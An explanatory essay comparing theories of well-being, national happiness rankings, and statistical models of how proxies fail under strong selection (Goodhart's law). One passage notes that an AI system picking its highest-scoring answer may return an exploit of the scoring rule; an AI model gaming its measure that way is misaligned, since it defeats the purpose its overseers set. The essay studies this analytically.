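# How rival theories of well-being come apart under extreme optimization

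## Three theories of well-being and why they usually agree

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have debated what it consists in since Plato, and the three main answers today are pleasure, getting what one wants, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The choice among them has rarely mattered in practice, because what improves a life by one standard usually improves it by the others. A doctor, for example, can treat a patient without settling which is right. The choice may start to matter if someone gains the power to raise one of these goods enormously without raising the others.

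Theories of well-being try to say what is good for a person in itself, rather than merely useful. Money, for example, helps people only through what it buys. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, tests for this difference by imagining a thing without everything that normally comes with it and asking whether it still does the person any good. A lottery win seems worthless if the winner immediately loses every penny in a foolish investment, and dental check-ups seem worthless for someone with no teeth, so their value must lie in what they usually bring. Well-being is also narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that giving to charity may be morally good while it remains an open question whether it is good *for* the giver.

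### The theories

The usual division into three comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to the book *Reasons and Persons*.

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known of the older hedonists, measured an experience by its length and intensity. Pleasure here includes the enjoyment of a hard problem as much as that of a hot bath. A hedonist can value friends and knowledge highly, but only for the experiences they lead to.

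According to desire theory, well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one notices. Parfit imagines someone who strongly wants not to be deceived, but whom others deceive without ever being found out. Hedonists see no harm in this because the person's experience is unchanged, but desire theorists think the deception makes the person worse off. Most defenders of the theory count only desires about one's own life, because otherwise my life would go better if a stranger I once pitied recovered, even if I never heard of them again. The theory owes much of its present standing to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people reveal when they choose.

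According to objective-list theory, several things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. Most such lists also include pleasure. Parfit ends his discussion with a hybrid view, in which well-being is enjoying what is worthwhile, so neither pleasure in worthless things nor knowledge without enjoyment is worth much.

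The theories are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Some philosophers doubt that the pleasures of drinking when thirsty, reading a tragedy and solving a puzzle share any common feeling. They instead define a pleasant experience as one that the person wants while having it. Hedonism and desire theory then overlap by definition, at least for desires about one's own states of mind. They still disagree about the undetected deception, which frustrates a desire without changing the person's experience.

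### One life, three verdicts

A fifty-year-old music teacher, for example, enjoys most of her days, sees two old friends every week, gets on with her grown son, and plays the cello well enough for a local quartet. For a year, a bad hip kept her awake at night and away from rehearsals, until a surgeon replaced the joint.

A hedonist sees many pleasant hours in this life, and a year of pain that the operation ended. A desire theorist notes that she has the friends, the music and the affection from her son that she wanted, and that she can now sleep and play again, as she also wanted. A list theorist counts friendship, parenthood and a developed skill, which the surgeon made it possible for her to use again. All three would call her life a good one and would have paid for the operation. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) makes the general point that someone happy,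 successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory.

How close is the match across a whole population? Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, put questionnaires to about 1,200 people online, mostly in Britain and the United States. They asked what emotions people typically felt and how far people had achieved objective goods, such as realizing their creative or intellectual potential. In two of the three samples they also asked people to name the six things they most wanted in life and to rate how far they were getting them. A correlation of 1 means that two measures move in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation. After a correction for measurement error, the results were these:

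| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and desire fulfillment | 0.71 |
| Desire fulfillment and objective goods | 0.66 |
| Pleasure and objective goods | 0.62 |

These correlations are high for psychology, but they still leave much of the variation unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which is about half for pleasure and desire fulfillment and under two-fifths for pleasure and objective goods. The true overlap may well be smaller, because all the measures were self-reported, and people who are cheerful or anxious to make a good impression tend to give high ratings on every question. Some traits also correlate much more strongly with one measure than with another. Open-mindedness correlated at 0.45 with the objective goods but at only 0.07 with desire fulfillment.

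### Where the agreement comes from

The theories usually agree partly because people tend to want worthwhile things. When Margolis and colleagues asked a separate group of 252 people for their six most important desires, the answers mostly concerned family, happiness, health, love, money, education and career. A list theorist would keep nearly all of these, except perhaps money, which is merely useful. Philosophers disagree about whether people want friendship because it is good for them or whether it is good for them because they want it, but both accounts predict that in ordinary lives people's desires will match what is on the list. That match depends on what people happen to be like. Heathwood describes Ira, a contented man who kept up friendships through his twenties because others had told him to, got nothing from them, and felt better off once he let them lapse. Ira lost something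 if friendship is good for everyone regardless of their wishes, but not if only his desires count. Few people are like Ira, but that is a fact about human beings and their history, and a mind with a different history could want anything at all.

Getting what one wants tends to bring pleasure, so desire theory and hedonism usually agree. Parfit describes a case in which they don't. Someone injects you with a drug that leaves you, every morning, with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure. Going without it would hurt, but you have a lifetime supply, so you never go without. If well-being is simply the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, then you gain 365 large benefits a year, even though your pleasure never increases. These benefits soon outweigh your standing wish that you had never become an addict. Parfit found that conclusion implausible and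 preferred to count only desires about one's life as a whole.

People also come to want what they enjoy. A man joins a choir to keep his sister company, enjoys it, and by spring wants to sing. This adaptation keeps wants and enjoyments roughly aligned over a lifetime without any planning. But people also stop wanting what they cannot have, so their desires can come to fit even poor circumstances. The Happier Lives Institute reports an objection that takes this to an extreme: if the only desires that count are the ones people choose for themselves, anyone could secure a perfect life by choosing to want only trivial things, such as having hair. Nobody can do this at will. Human wants change slowly and mostly follow experience, and wants and enjoyments will stay aligned only as long as that remains true.

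For policy, the most important reason the theories agree is that people mostly help each other indirectly. Governments, charities and parents mostly provide all-purpose means such as money, education and health care, and leave the recipients to turn these into whatever makes their lives go well. The surgeon who replaced the teacher's hip did not need to know whether pleasure or music made her life good. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, calls this agreement "a contingent fact about our world". It depends on helpers having no more direct route. Someone who could reliably produce pleasure in a brain would not need to go through health or education, and the other goods those bring would no longer come as a by-product.

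Another cause, according to Forethought, is how philosophers select theories. A theory of well-being gains followers by fitting people's intuitions about familiar cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform, so the theories that survive all fit the same cases. They can still disagree elsewhere, just as many curves can pass through the same few points. The formulas *x*, *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) and *x* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) give identical values at 0, 1 and 2, but at 10 they give 10, 730 and −710. Agreement on the familiar cases is therefore poor evidence of agreement elsewhere, since a theory had to fit those cases to be taken seriously at all.

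Some writers suggest building on the links between the goods. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to support human flourishing, does not choose among the theories. It instead describes a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. This is sensible advice for helping people as they now are. But every link in the cycle is a cause of the kind just described, and optimizing hard enough for one good might bypass all of them.

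### Optimizers, proxies and the thesis

An optimizer is an agent or process that searches many options for the one that scores highest on some measure. Hiring panels and route planners are both optimizers. A proxy is a measure that people use in place of what they care about because the two usually go together. For example, teachers use exam marks as a proxy for understanding. A welfare target is the measure of well-being that someone tells an optimizer to raise.

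Whether a welfare target is a proxy depends on which theory of well-being is true. For a hedonist, pleasure is the goal itself, but a list theorist regards it as one good among several, and total pleasure as at best a proxy for how well a life is going. So an optimizer that succeeded perfectly at raising pleasure could make no mistake by hedonist standards but a very large one by the other theories' standards.

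"Extreme" here means far from any life yet lived, such as the life of a being designed only for bliss. The happiest person alive is not an extreme case, because she still sleeps, has wants and needs company, and her nervous system links these things much as other people's do. The optimizer's power matters because a weak one can only choose among familiar kinds of lives, where the correlations give some protection, while a powerful one can create options that nobody has ever seen.

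The thesis to be tested is that the theories support conflicting judgments about well-being when a powerful optimizer maximizes one welfare target as far as possible. It contains three claims that each need separate evidence.

1. The theories' best outcomes differ.
2. Each theory's best outcome is poor by the standards of the others.
3. No single welfare target is therefore safe.

Theories of well-being can disagree about which outcome is best even when each theory loses little under the other's choice. Suppose one future scores 100 for pleasure and 95 for objective goods, and another scores 95 and 100. Hedonists and list theorists will rank them in opposite orders, but whichever future is chosen, the losing side gives up only five points. If the scores are instead 100 and 2 for one future and 2 and 100 for the other, the losing side gives up nearly everything. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander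 drew this contrast on his blog Slate Star Codex while discussing moral systems in general. He observed that turning all the matter in the universe into euphoric nervous tissue might be ideal for one kind of utilitarian, but would be abominable rather than second best from a religious point of view.

"Poor" is ambiguous too, since it can mean either bad or far short of what was possible. Most lists include pleasure, so a list theorist need not call a blissful but ignorant population badly off, and may say only that it has missed most of what it could have had. A hybrid theorist would judge it more harshly, because on that view pleasure in nothing worthwhile counts for little or nothing. How bad the mismatch looks therefore depends on how a theory combines goods as well as on which goods it includes.

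A single target can be safe even if the mismatch is severe. Someone who knew that hedonism was true could safely set pleasure as the target, despite the objections of list theorists. The danger arises for people who are unsure which theory is right, or who must act for others who disagree, and only if the optimizer is strong enough to reach outcomes on which the theories disagree. Across its examples of possible moral error, Forethought says that there is "often no safe option", meaning none that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. Failing to guarantee a great outcome is much less bad than guaranteeing a poor one, and an optimizer that stopped early, or pursued several goods at once, might avoid both.

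## Ranking nations by happiness, by life evaluation and by meaning

Which country leads depends on the survey question, so national happiness rankings let us compare the goods that the theories favor. Finland leads when people rate their lives as a whole, and Latin American countries do best when people report the previous day's emotions. Indonesia ranks first among 22 countries on a questionnaire that also covers health, character and relationships. People in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives have meaning.

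### What the surveys ask

Most of the figures come from the Gallup World Poll, in which the American polling company Gallup surveys some 140 countries, interviewing about 1,000 people a year in most of them. The annual World Happiness Report ranks countries by the answers to one question from this poll, the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on now. The answer is a life evaluation, a person's rating of their life as a whole. A country's score is its average answer over three years.

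Positive affect is how much pleasant emotion a person reports. Gallup asks three yes-or-no questions about it: whether people felt enjoyment during a lot of the previous day, whether they smiled or laughed a lot, and whether they learned or did something interesting. The World Happiness Report averages the answers. Gallup's Positive Experience Index adds two more questions, on feeling well rested and being treated with respect. According to Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* (2026), the index is the percentage of answers that are yes, and the world scored 70 in 2025.

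Surveys measure life satisfaction by asking, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0 to 10, as on the ladder, but they aren't asked to picture the best life they could have.

The Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities run with Gallup, tries to cover more of life. Its first results, from 202,898 people in 22 countries, appeared in *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). The index has twelve questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10, with two for each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The happiness questions cover life satisfaction and how happy people usually feel. For meaning, people rate how well they understand their purpose in life and how worthwhile their activities seem. For character, they rate how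 true it is that they always act to promote good and that they can give up some happiness now for more later. VanderWeele and colleagues publish the average both with and without the two financial questions, because they take no position on whether money is part of well-being or only a cause of it.

### The rankings side by side

The 2026 ladder ranking appears in *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report. For emotions, Gallup's *Global Emotions 2026* (2026) lists the five highest countries on each of the five positive questions, based on interviews in 2025. The last column of the table shows how many of those lists each country appears on.

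| Country | Ladder score | Ladder rank (of 147) | Flourishing rank (of 22) | Top-five places for positive experiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 7.764 | 1 | not surveyed | 0 |
| Costa Rica | 7.439 | 4 | not surveyed | 3 |
| Sweden | 7.255 | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| Israel | 7.187 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Paraguay | 6.198 | 57 | not surveyed | 4 |
| Japan | 6.130 | 61 | 22 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 5.617 | 87 | 1 | 2 |

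The flourishing ranks here include the financial questions. Without them Sweden drops to 18th, while Indonesia stays first and Japan last.

A rank out of 147 is hard to compare with a rank out of 22, so it helps to rank only the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study by their ladder scores. Sweden comes first, Japan 13th and Indonesia 14th. Egypt comes last on the ladder but seventh for flourishing. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.02, or −0.09 without the financial questions, so in this group a high place on one list does not predict a high place on the other.

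Different countries lead the emotion rankings. Helliwell and colleagues report that six of the ten countries with the most positive emotion are Latin American and two are Southeast Asian, while Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa have one each. The World Economic Forum's *These are the world's most positive countries* (2019) shows a similar pattern in earlier data, with Paraguay first at a score of 85 and Indonesia the only top-ten country outside Latin America. Jon Clifton of Gallup said at the time that Latin Americans might not rate their lives as highly as Nordic people do, but that nobody laughed, smiled and enjoyed themselves more.

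Costa Rica was a common example of this contrast in 2018, but it no longer fits. BBC Travel's *The world's happiest countries for 2026* (2026) notes that it rose from 23rd on the ladder in 2023 to fourth in 2026. It is also in Gallup's top five for enjoyment, laughter and being treated with respect, so it is near the top on both measures. Denmark comes close to this, ranking third on the ladder and first for enjoyment, with 91% answering yes. Paraguay is now a better example, with four top-five places for positive experiences but only 57th place on the ladder.

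Finns approve of their lives and also report good day-to-day experiences. In Gallup's *Global Emotions 2025*, which covers interviews from 2024, Finland ranked third for learning or doing something interesting and had the second-lowest rate of anger, at 5%.

Ranking nations by meaning gives yet another order. In 2014 the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 nations and found that life satisfaction was higher in rich nations, but that people in poor nations more often said their lives had an important purpose or meaning, partly because they were more religious. The Global Flourishing Study found a similar pattern, though it covers no low-income countries. Its middle-income countries scored higher than its rich ones on meaning, character and close relationships, while the rich ones scored higher on financial security and life evaluation, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School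 of Public Health's *Measuring a life well lived*. Religion matters here too, with people who attend services more than once a week averaging 7.67 for flourishing across the 22 countries, compared with 6.86 for those who never attend.

### Money, status and the ladder

Income seems to be the main reason countries rank differently on the ladder than on the other measures. Helliwell and colleagues tried to predict national scores from six factors: income per head, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Their results imply that a country with ten times the income of an otherwise similar one would score about 0.7 of a point higher on the ladder. They found no significant link between income and positive emotion. Having someone to count on and feeling free were associated with higher scores on both the ladder and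 positive emotion, which may explain how Costa Rica, though poorer than the Nordic countries, can score well on both. Latin American countries generally score about half a point higher on the ladder than the six factors predict.

The wording of the ladder question may partly explain why its answers are linked with income. Because a ladder has a top and a bottom, people may compare themselves with others when they answer. Qualitative research by Nilsson and colleagues suggests that people choosing a step think mainly about money and social status, and much less about things like their relationships.

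Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, tested this idea on the Global Flourishing Study, in which people answered both the ladder question and the life satisfaction question. They expected the ladder to track the financial questions more closely and life satisfaction to track everything else. Within each country they correlated both measures with the other eleven questions, and then averaged across countries:

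| Area | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Usual happiness | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Meaning | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Health | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Relationships | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Financial security | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Character | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Their prediction was half right. Life satisfaction had the higher average correlation in all 22 countries, and in 14 of them it also correlated more strongly with the financial questions. But the ladder's correlations with happiness, meaning and relationships are noticeably weaker than life satisfaction's, while its correlations with the financial questions are only slightly weaker, so money makes up a larger part of whatever the ladder measures. The gap could be wider in ordinary surveys, because interviewers in this study also mentioned the ladder before the flourishing questions, including the one on life satisfaction.

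Even usual happiness and life satisfaction, the closest pair in the table, share only about half their variation, and for the ladder the share is about a third. The correlations also vary by place. Life satisfaction's average correlation with the other questions is 0.72 in Hong Kong but only 0.24 in Kenya. Perhaps the parts of a good life are more closely related in Hong Kong, or people there tend to give similar answers to every question.

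These are correlations between individuals, so they cannot directly show how national rankings would change if life satisfaction replaced the ladder. Padgett and colleagues expect that attention would shift from countries such as Sweden toward Indonesia and the Philippines.

### How much is an artifact of the surveys

Some populations may report more emotion of every kind, positive and negative. Gallup has acknowledged this, according to the World Economic Forum (2015), which noted that people in some countries report both many positive and many negative emotions. Clifton, quoted by India TV on an earlier poll, conceded that the results partly reflect how readily a culture expresses emotion, but he still thought the top-ranked countries had more positive feeling.

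Gallup's negative questions offer a rough check on whether some countries rank high for positive experiences because their people tend to say yes to any question. Senegal fits that pattern, since it is in the top five for laughter and for doing something interesting but also for physical pain. Costa Rica and Paraguay seem to be exceptions, since neither is in the top five for anger, sadness, stress, worry or pain. Laos is a clearer exception, because 92% of people there said they had smiled or laughed a lot, among the highest figures in the world, but only 63% said that others had treated them with respect all day, among the lowest. A general habit of saying yes would have raised both figures. However, these lists show only the extremes, so a milder habit could still lift a country several places.

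Indonesians gave themselves an average of 8.10 on the flourishing index but 5.6 on the ladder, which also runs from 0 to 10. A general preference for high numbers would not explain this gap, but a preference that applied only to some questions could. Several of the flourishing questions ask people to endorse a flattering statement about themselves, and politeness or piety might make it hard to disagree.

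A second flourishing index, which relies less on such statements, helps to decide between the possibilities. Shiba, Cowden and colleagues (2022), in *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, built it from fifteen items in the Gallup World Poll for 162 countries between 2009 and 2019. To measure character, for example, they used answers about whether people had volunteered, given money to charity or helped a stranger in the past month. They ranked Australia third, the United States eighth and Egypt 148th, but the Global Flourishing Study ranks Egypt above both of the others. The studies cover different years, but it's hard to believe that life in Egypt improved that much. The difference more likely comes from the questions asked.

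Indonesia does well on both indexes. Shiba and colleagues ranked it tenth for flourishing and 89th on the ladder, so the gap between its flourishing and ladder ranks appears with both questionnaires and is probably real. Sweden's poor showing is less robust, since it ranked 21st of 162 on their index and eighth on the ladder, a small difference.

The effect of translation is harder to assess. The World Happiness Report favors the ladder partly because the question avoids words such as "happiness" and "satisfaction", which may not have exact equivalents in other languages. Questions about purpose and worthwhile activity rely on such words. The samples also have problems. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Argentine sample overrepresents the least educated people, and that some Israelis answered before the war that began in October 2023 and others after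 it.

Survey artifacts therefore explain some of the disagreement, and perhaps most of it for countries such as Egypt, but nobody has measured how much they explain overall. Broad contrasts that recur across several surveys, such as Latin America's high positive emotion or the link between income and ladder scores, are trustworthy, but a country's exact rank deserves little weight.

### Agreement at the top and at the bottom

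War and hunger can damage enjoyment, plans and friendships all at once, so measures of well-being should agree more about the worst-off countries than about the best-off. Afghanistan fits this prediction. It has the least positive emotion of any country in the poll, and its ladder score of 1.446 is the lowest, 1.8 points below Sierra Leone's, the next-lowest.

The data from Shiba and colleagues are more mixed. The four countries that scored lowest for flourishing (South Sudan, Burundi, Togo and the Central African Republic) were also the four lowest on the ladder, but the top four did not overlap. New Zealand, Ireland, Australia and Canada led for flourishing, and Denmark, Finland, Switzerland and Norway led on the ladder. In groups of 25, the two measures agreed more at the top than at the bottom. They shared 18 of their 25 highest countries but only 12 of their 25 lowest. Greece and Serbia,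 for example, scored very low for flourishing but were in the middle on the ladder.

The rankings match closely at the very bottom partly for statistical reasons. In the 2026 ladder ranking, the top twenty countries are within one point of each other, while the bottom twenty span about three times that range. Small errors, or small real differences between two measures, can therefore reorder the top countries more easily than the last few. The flourishing index also includes the ladder as one of its fifteen items, which creates some agreement throughout the rankings.

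The leading countries have such similar scores that choosing the leader on one measure need not mean a large loss on the other. Denmark, which led on the ladder, scored 7.45 for flourishing, only about a quarter of a point behind New Zealand. The losses are larger in the Global Flourishing Study. Sweden leads its 22 countries on the ladder but is a full point behind Indonesia for flourishing, where only 2.2 points separate first from last. Indonesia is 1.6 points behind Sweden on the ladder, where the range is 3.4. Choosing either country by its best measure therefore gives up nearly half the range on the other. Israel is second on both lists, and someone unsure which measure to trust could choose it and give up less than a tenth of a point on the ladder and about a quarter of a point for flourishing.

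### From survey answers to theories of well-being

None of these measures is a theory of well-being. Positive affect comes closest to hedonism, but it counts a yes from someone who quietly enjoyed an afternoon the same as one from someone in ecstasy. Bentham would have weighed both how long the pleasure lasted and how intense it was. A hedonist would also subtract unpleasant experience, which Gallup counts separately.

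The ladder resembles desire theory in that people judge their lives against their own idea of the best life. But they can only judge what they know about. The person in Parfit's example, who never discovers that others are deceiving them, might choose step nine even though one of their strongest desires is unfulfilled.

The flourishing index mostly records how people feel about the items it lists, even though it looks like an objective list. Someone can be wrongly sure that she understands her purpose in life, and a theorist who counts knowledge as a good would care about the mistake. The index also includes happiness and life satisfaction, so it overlaps with the other measures.

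Researchers do not always choose a measure that matches their theory of well-being. The World Happiness Report's glossary treats health, wealth and relationships as good because they help us to feel good, which is close to hedonism. But the report ranks countries by life evaluation, on the grounds that it is more stable than yesterday's emotions and gives a fuller picture of a life.

Comparing nations is only a mild test of whether theories of well-being diverge under extreme optimization. Finland's score did not come from a search through possible societies for the highest ladder rating. The ranking covers fewer than 150 countries, and each score is an average over thousands of ordinary people, so exceptional lives barely affect it. The questions also have a ceiling, so if every Dane reported enjoyment, the survey could not measure any further improvement.

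A government could still adopt one of these measures as a welfare target. Helliwell and colleagues recommend something close to this, since they want governments to use life evaluations to settle trade-offs between policies. Padgett and colleagues worry that a focus on the ladder would favor economic growth at the expense of meaning, character and relationships. That worry is reasonable for a policy aimed mainly at income, but weaker for policies that give people more freedom or someone to count on, because freedom and social support are both associated with higher ladder scores and more positive emotion.

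## Picking the best life out of many by a single measure

Suppose that a selector examines *n* possible lives and keeps the most pleasant one, ignoring everything else. If pleasure and the other goods are correlated in the ordinary way, the chosen life will be far above average by other standards, though probably not the best by any of them. For it to be bad by those standards, an imperfect correlation isn't enough; the measure's errors would have to follow an unusual pattern, or the relationship between the goods would have to change at the extremes.

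### Why the winner on one measure seldom wins on another

In 2014 the doctor Gregory Lewis asked why the tallest people are not the best basketball players and the fastest servers are not the best tennis players. He accepted that extremes can have drawbacks, such as great height perhaps making a player clumsy, but he thought the pattern was too common for every case to involve a drawback. He offered an explanation that doesn't depend on drawbacks.

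If we plot many lives on a graph, with pleasure on the horizontal axis and a second good on the vertical axis, and the two are correlated, the points form a tilted ellipse. A higher correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but its ends stay rounded unless the correlation is perfect, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. The most pleasant life is therefore close to the best on the second good, but not the best. People describe this effect by saying that the "tails come apart", where the tails are the thin ends of a distribution.

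Lewis also gave a version without geometry, in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Ten people are four standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above average in intelligence. Only about 2% of people are more than two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so probably none of the ten is. But about 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and around eleven of them should be that conscientious. Their scores on the two traits add up to five, compared with four for a brilliant person of average conscientiousness. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group with slightly lower intelligence.

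### How much the selector gives up

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if both measures follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When their correlation is *r*, each life's second score is

second score = *r* × pleasure score + √(1 − *r*²) × noise,

where the noise is another standard normal variable, unrelated to pleasure. The noise averages zero at every level of pleasure, so the expected second score is simply *r* times the pleasure score. The ellipse has the same property, since its rightmost point is *r* times as far up as it is to the right.

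The table uses *r* = 0.59, the average correlation that Padgett and colleagues found between usual happiness and the Cantril ladder. All scores are in standard deviations above average.

| Lives to choose from | Expected pleasure score of the chosen life | Expected second score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.87 | 1.99 |

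The shortfall is the loss to someone who cares only about the second good. They could expect a score of 4.86 if they selected directly for that good from a million lives, but they get 2.87.

The shortfall nearly doubles between the first row and the last, but so does the second score, which stays at 59% of the best available. The chance that the chosen life is below average on the second good falls from about 4% with 100 lives to less than one in a thousand with a million. The shortfall also grows very slowly. It would take roughly 10²² lives to reach four standard deviations, and the second score would then be almost six.

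Picking a life by one measure misses some of the value available on a second measure, but it does not lower the expected score on that measure. This supports the claim that different theories of well-being favor different lives, but not the claim that each theory's favorite is poor by the standards of the others. Someone who can observe only pleasure should still pick the most pleasant life, because no other choice has a higher expected score on the second measure.

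### How proxies fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) separates several mechanisms that can cause this. The shortfall in the table is what they call regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the part of the score unrelated to the goal. In their simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. They consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

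Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions in which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, people may have learned too simple a rule from too narrow a range of cases. If friendship increases with pleasure up to a point and then declines, for example, a straight line might fit every ordinary life well and still be badly wrong about extreme ones. Second, a different process may take over beyond some threshold. Wind speed, for instance, varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Pleasure might have a similar threshold, beyond which direct brain stimulation replaces friends, work and music as its main source.

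The taxonomy also includes causal Goodhart, in which intervening on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which agents with other aims manipulate the proxy.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, liken regressional Goodhart to interpolation, or estimating within the range of the data, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, or estimating beyond it. They find extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because it may not show up under weak optimization.

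To see how this could happen, suppose we change the example so that one life in a billion consists of uninterrupted drugged bliss, scoring 10 for pleasure and −5 for the second good, while all other lives follow the normal model. These rare lives change the overall correlation by less than one ten-millionth. A selector with a million lives has a one-in-a-thousand chance of encountering one, but a selector with ten billion almost certainly will, and will choose it because the most pleasant of the other lives scores only about 6.4 for pleasure. The expected score for the second good, which had been climbing toward 4, then drops to −5.

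*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an AI system that generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one can only return an answer it has already generated. Whether it finds an exploit therefore depends on how rare the exploit is and how many answers the system generates. The same limit protects a process that picks from a given set of lives, but not an optimizer that designs lives.

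### When the error has a heavy tail

Selection can also go wrong without any such change, depending on how the errors in the measure are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the model

measure = goal + discrepancy.

For a list theorist, the goal might be how well a life goes overall, and the measure might be the life's pleasure score. The discrepancy would then be the part of that score that does not reflect how well the life goes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They keep only the cases that score above a cutoff and ask what happens as the cutoff rises.

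If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining cases shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The results are worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail because some people are thousands of times richer than average, whereas nobody is even twice the average height.

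If the discrepancy between the score and the goal follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation between score and goal can turn negative among top scores. Suppose the goal ranges from 0 to 1 and a life must score at least 10 to pass. The best possible life then needs a discrepancy of at least 9, and the worst needs at least 10. Under a power law, the expected overshoot is proportional to the discrepancy required. If the overshoot is half that amount, the best life has an expected discrepancy of 13.5 and an expected score of 14.5 when it passes, while the worst has an expected score of 15. Among lives that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher. This doesn't happen with normally distributed discrepancies, because their expected overshoot shrinks as the required discrepancy grows.

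As the cutoff rises in this power-law case, the expected value of the goal first increases, then falls back to that of a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for when selection becomes too strict. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. No pair of well-being measures comes close to that. But the rule is for power-law discrepancies, and with normally distributed ones a correlation of 0.59 was enough for the second good to keep rising. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the discrepancy, the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest scorers.

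Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* why tails matter. A very high total can come from two fairly unlikely values or one extremely unlikely value. With normal distributions, the pair is more probable, so the winner has some of each ingredient. With heavy tails, the single extreme value is more probable, and it belongs to the ingredient with the heavier tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent and its tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, strict selection leaves the goal's expected value at its original average. If the error is independent and light-tailed, the goal's expected value rises without limit as selection gets stricter, provided the goal has no upper bound.

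A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you started is not very bad. The reply was that the name echoes the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting", and that an independent error cannot produce anything worse than the average, though extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

For selection to do harm, the error must depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They call the effect benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though the measure becomes less and less informative, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even if they are correlated. The example with *r* = 0.59 meets this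 condition, and their formula gives the same factor of 0.59.

They also construct a strong case, in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail and is usually largest when the goal is close to zero. Stricter selection then drives the goal to zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, because a large discrepancy is even stronger evidence that the goal is low.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze the selector's exact procedure, keeping the highest-scoring of *n* candidates. They assume that the goal has a fixed maximum, and their results depend on the type of error:

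| Error in the measure | Expected goal of the chosen candidate as *n* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises to the maximum |
| Exponential tails | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Heavy tails | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for the worst candidates | Can fall below the average |

The first three rows assume that the error is independent of the goal. In the last row, the worst candidates have the most widely scattered scores, so they supply most of the extreme scores. Gui and colleagues simulated this case with up to 512 candidates. In the worst run, the average quality of the chosen candidate fell 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a randomly chosen one. A measure that fails this way can still look good on ordinary tests, since one that failed in the simulations ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

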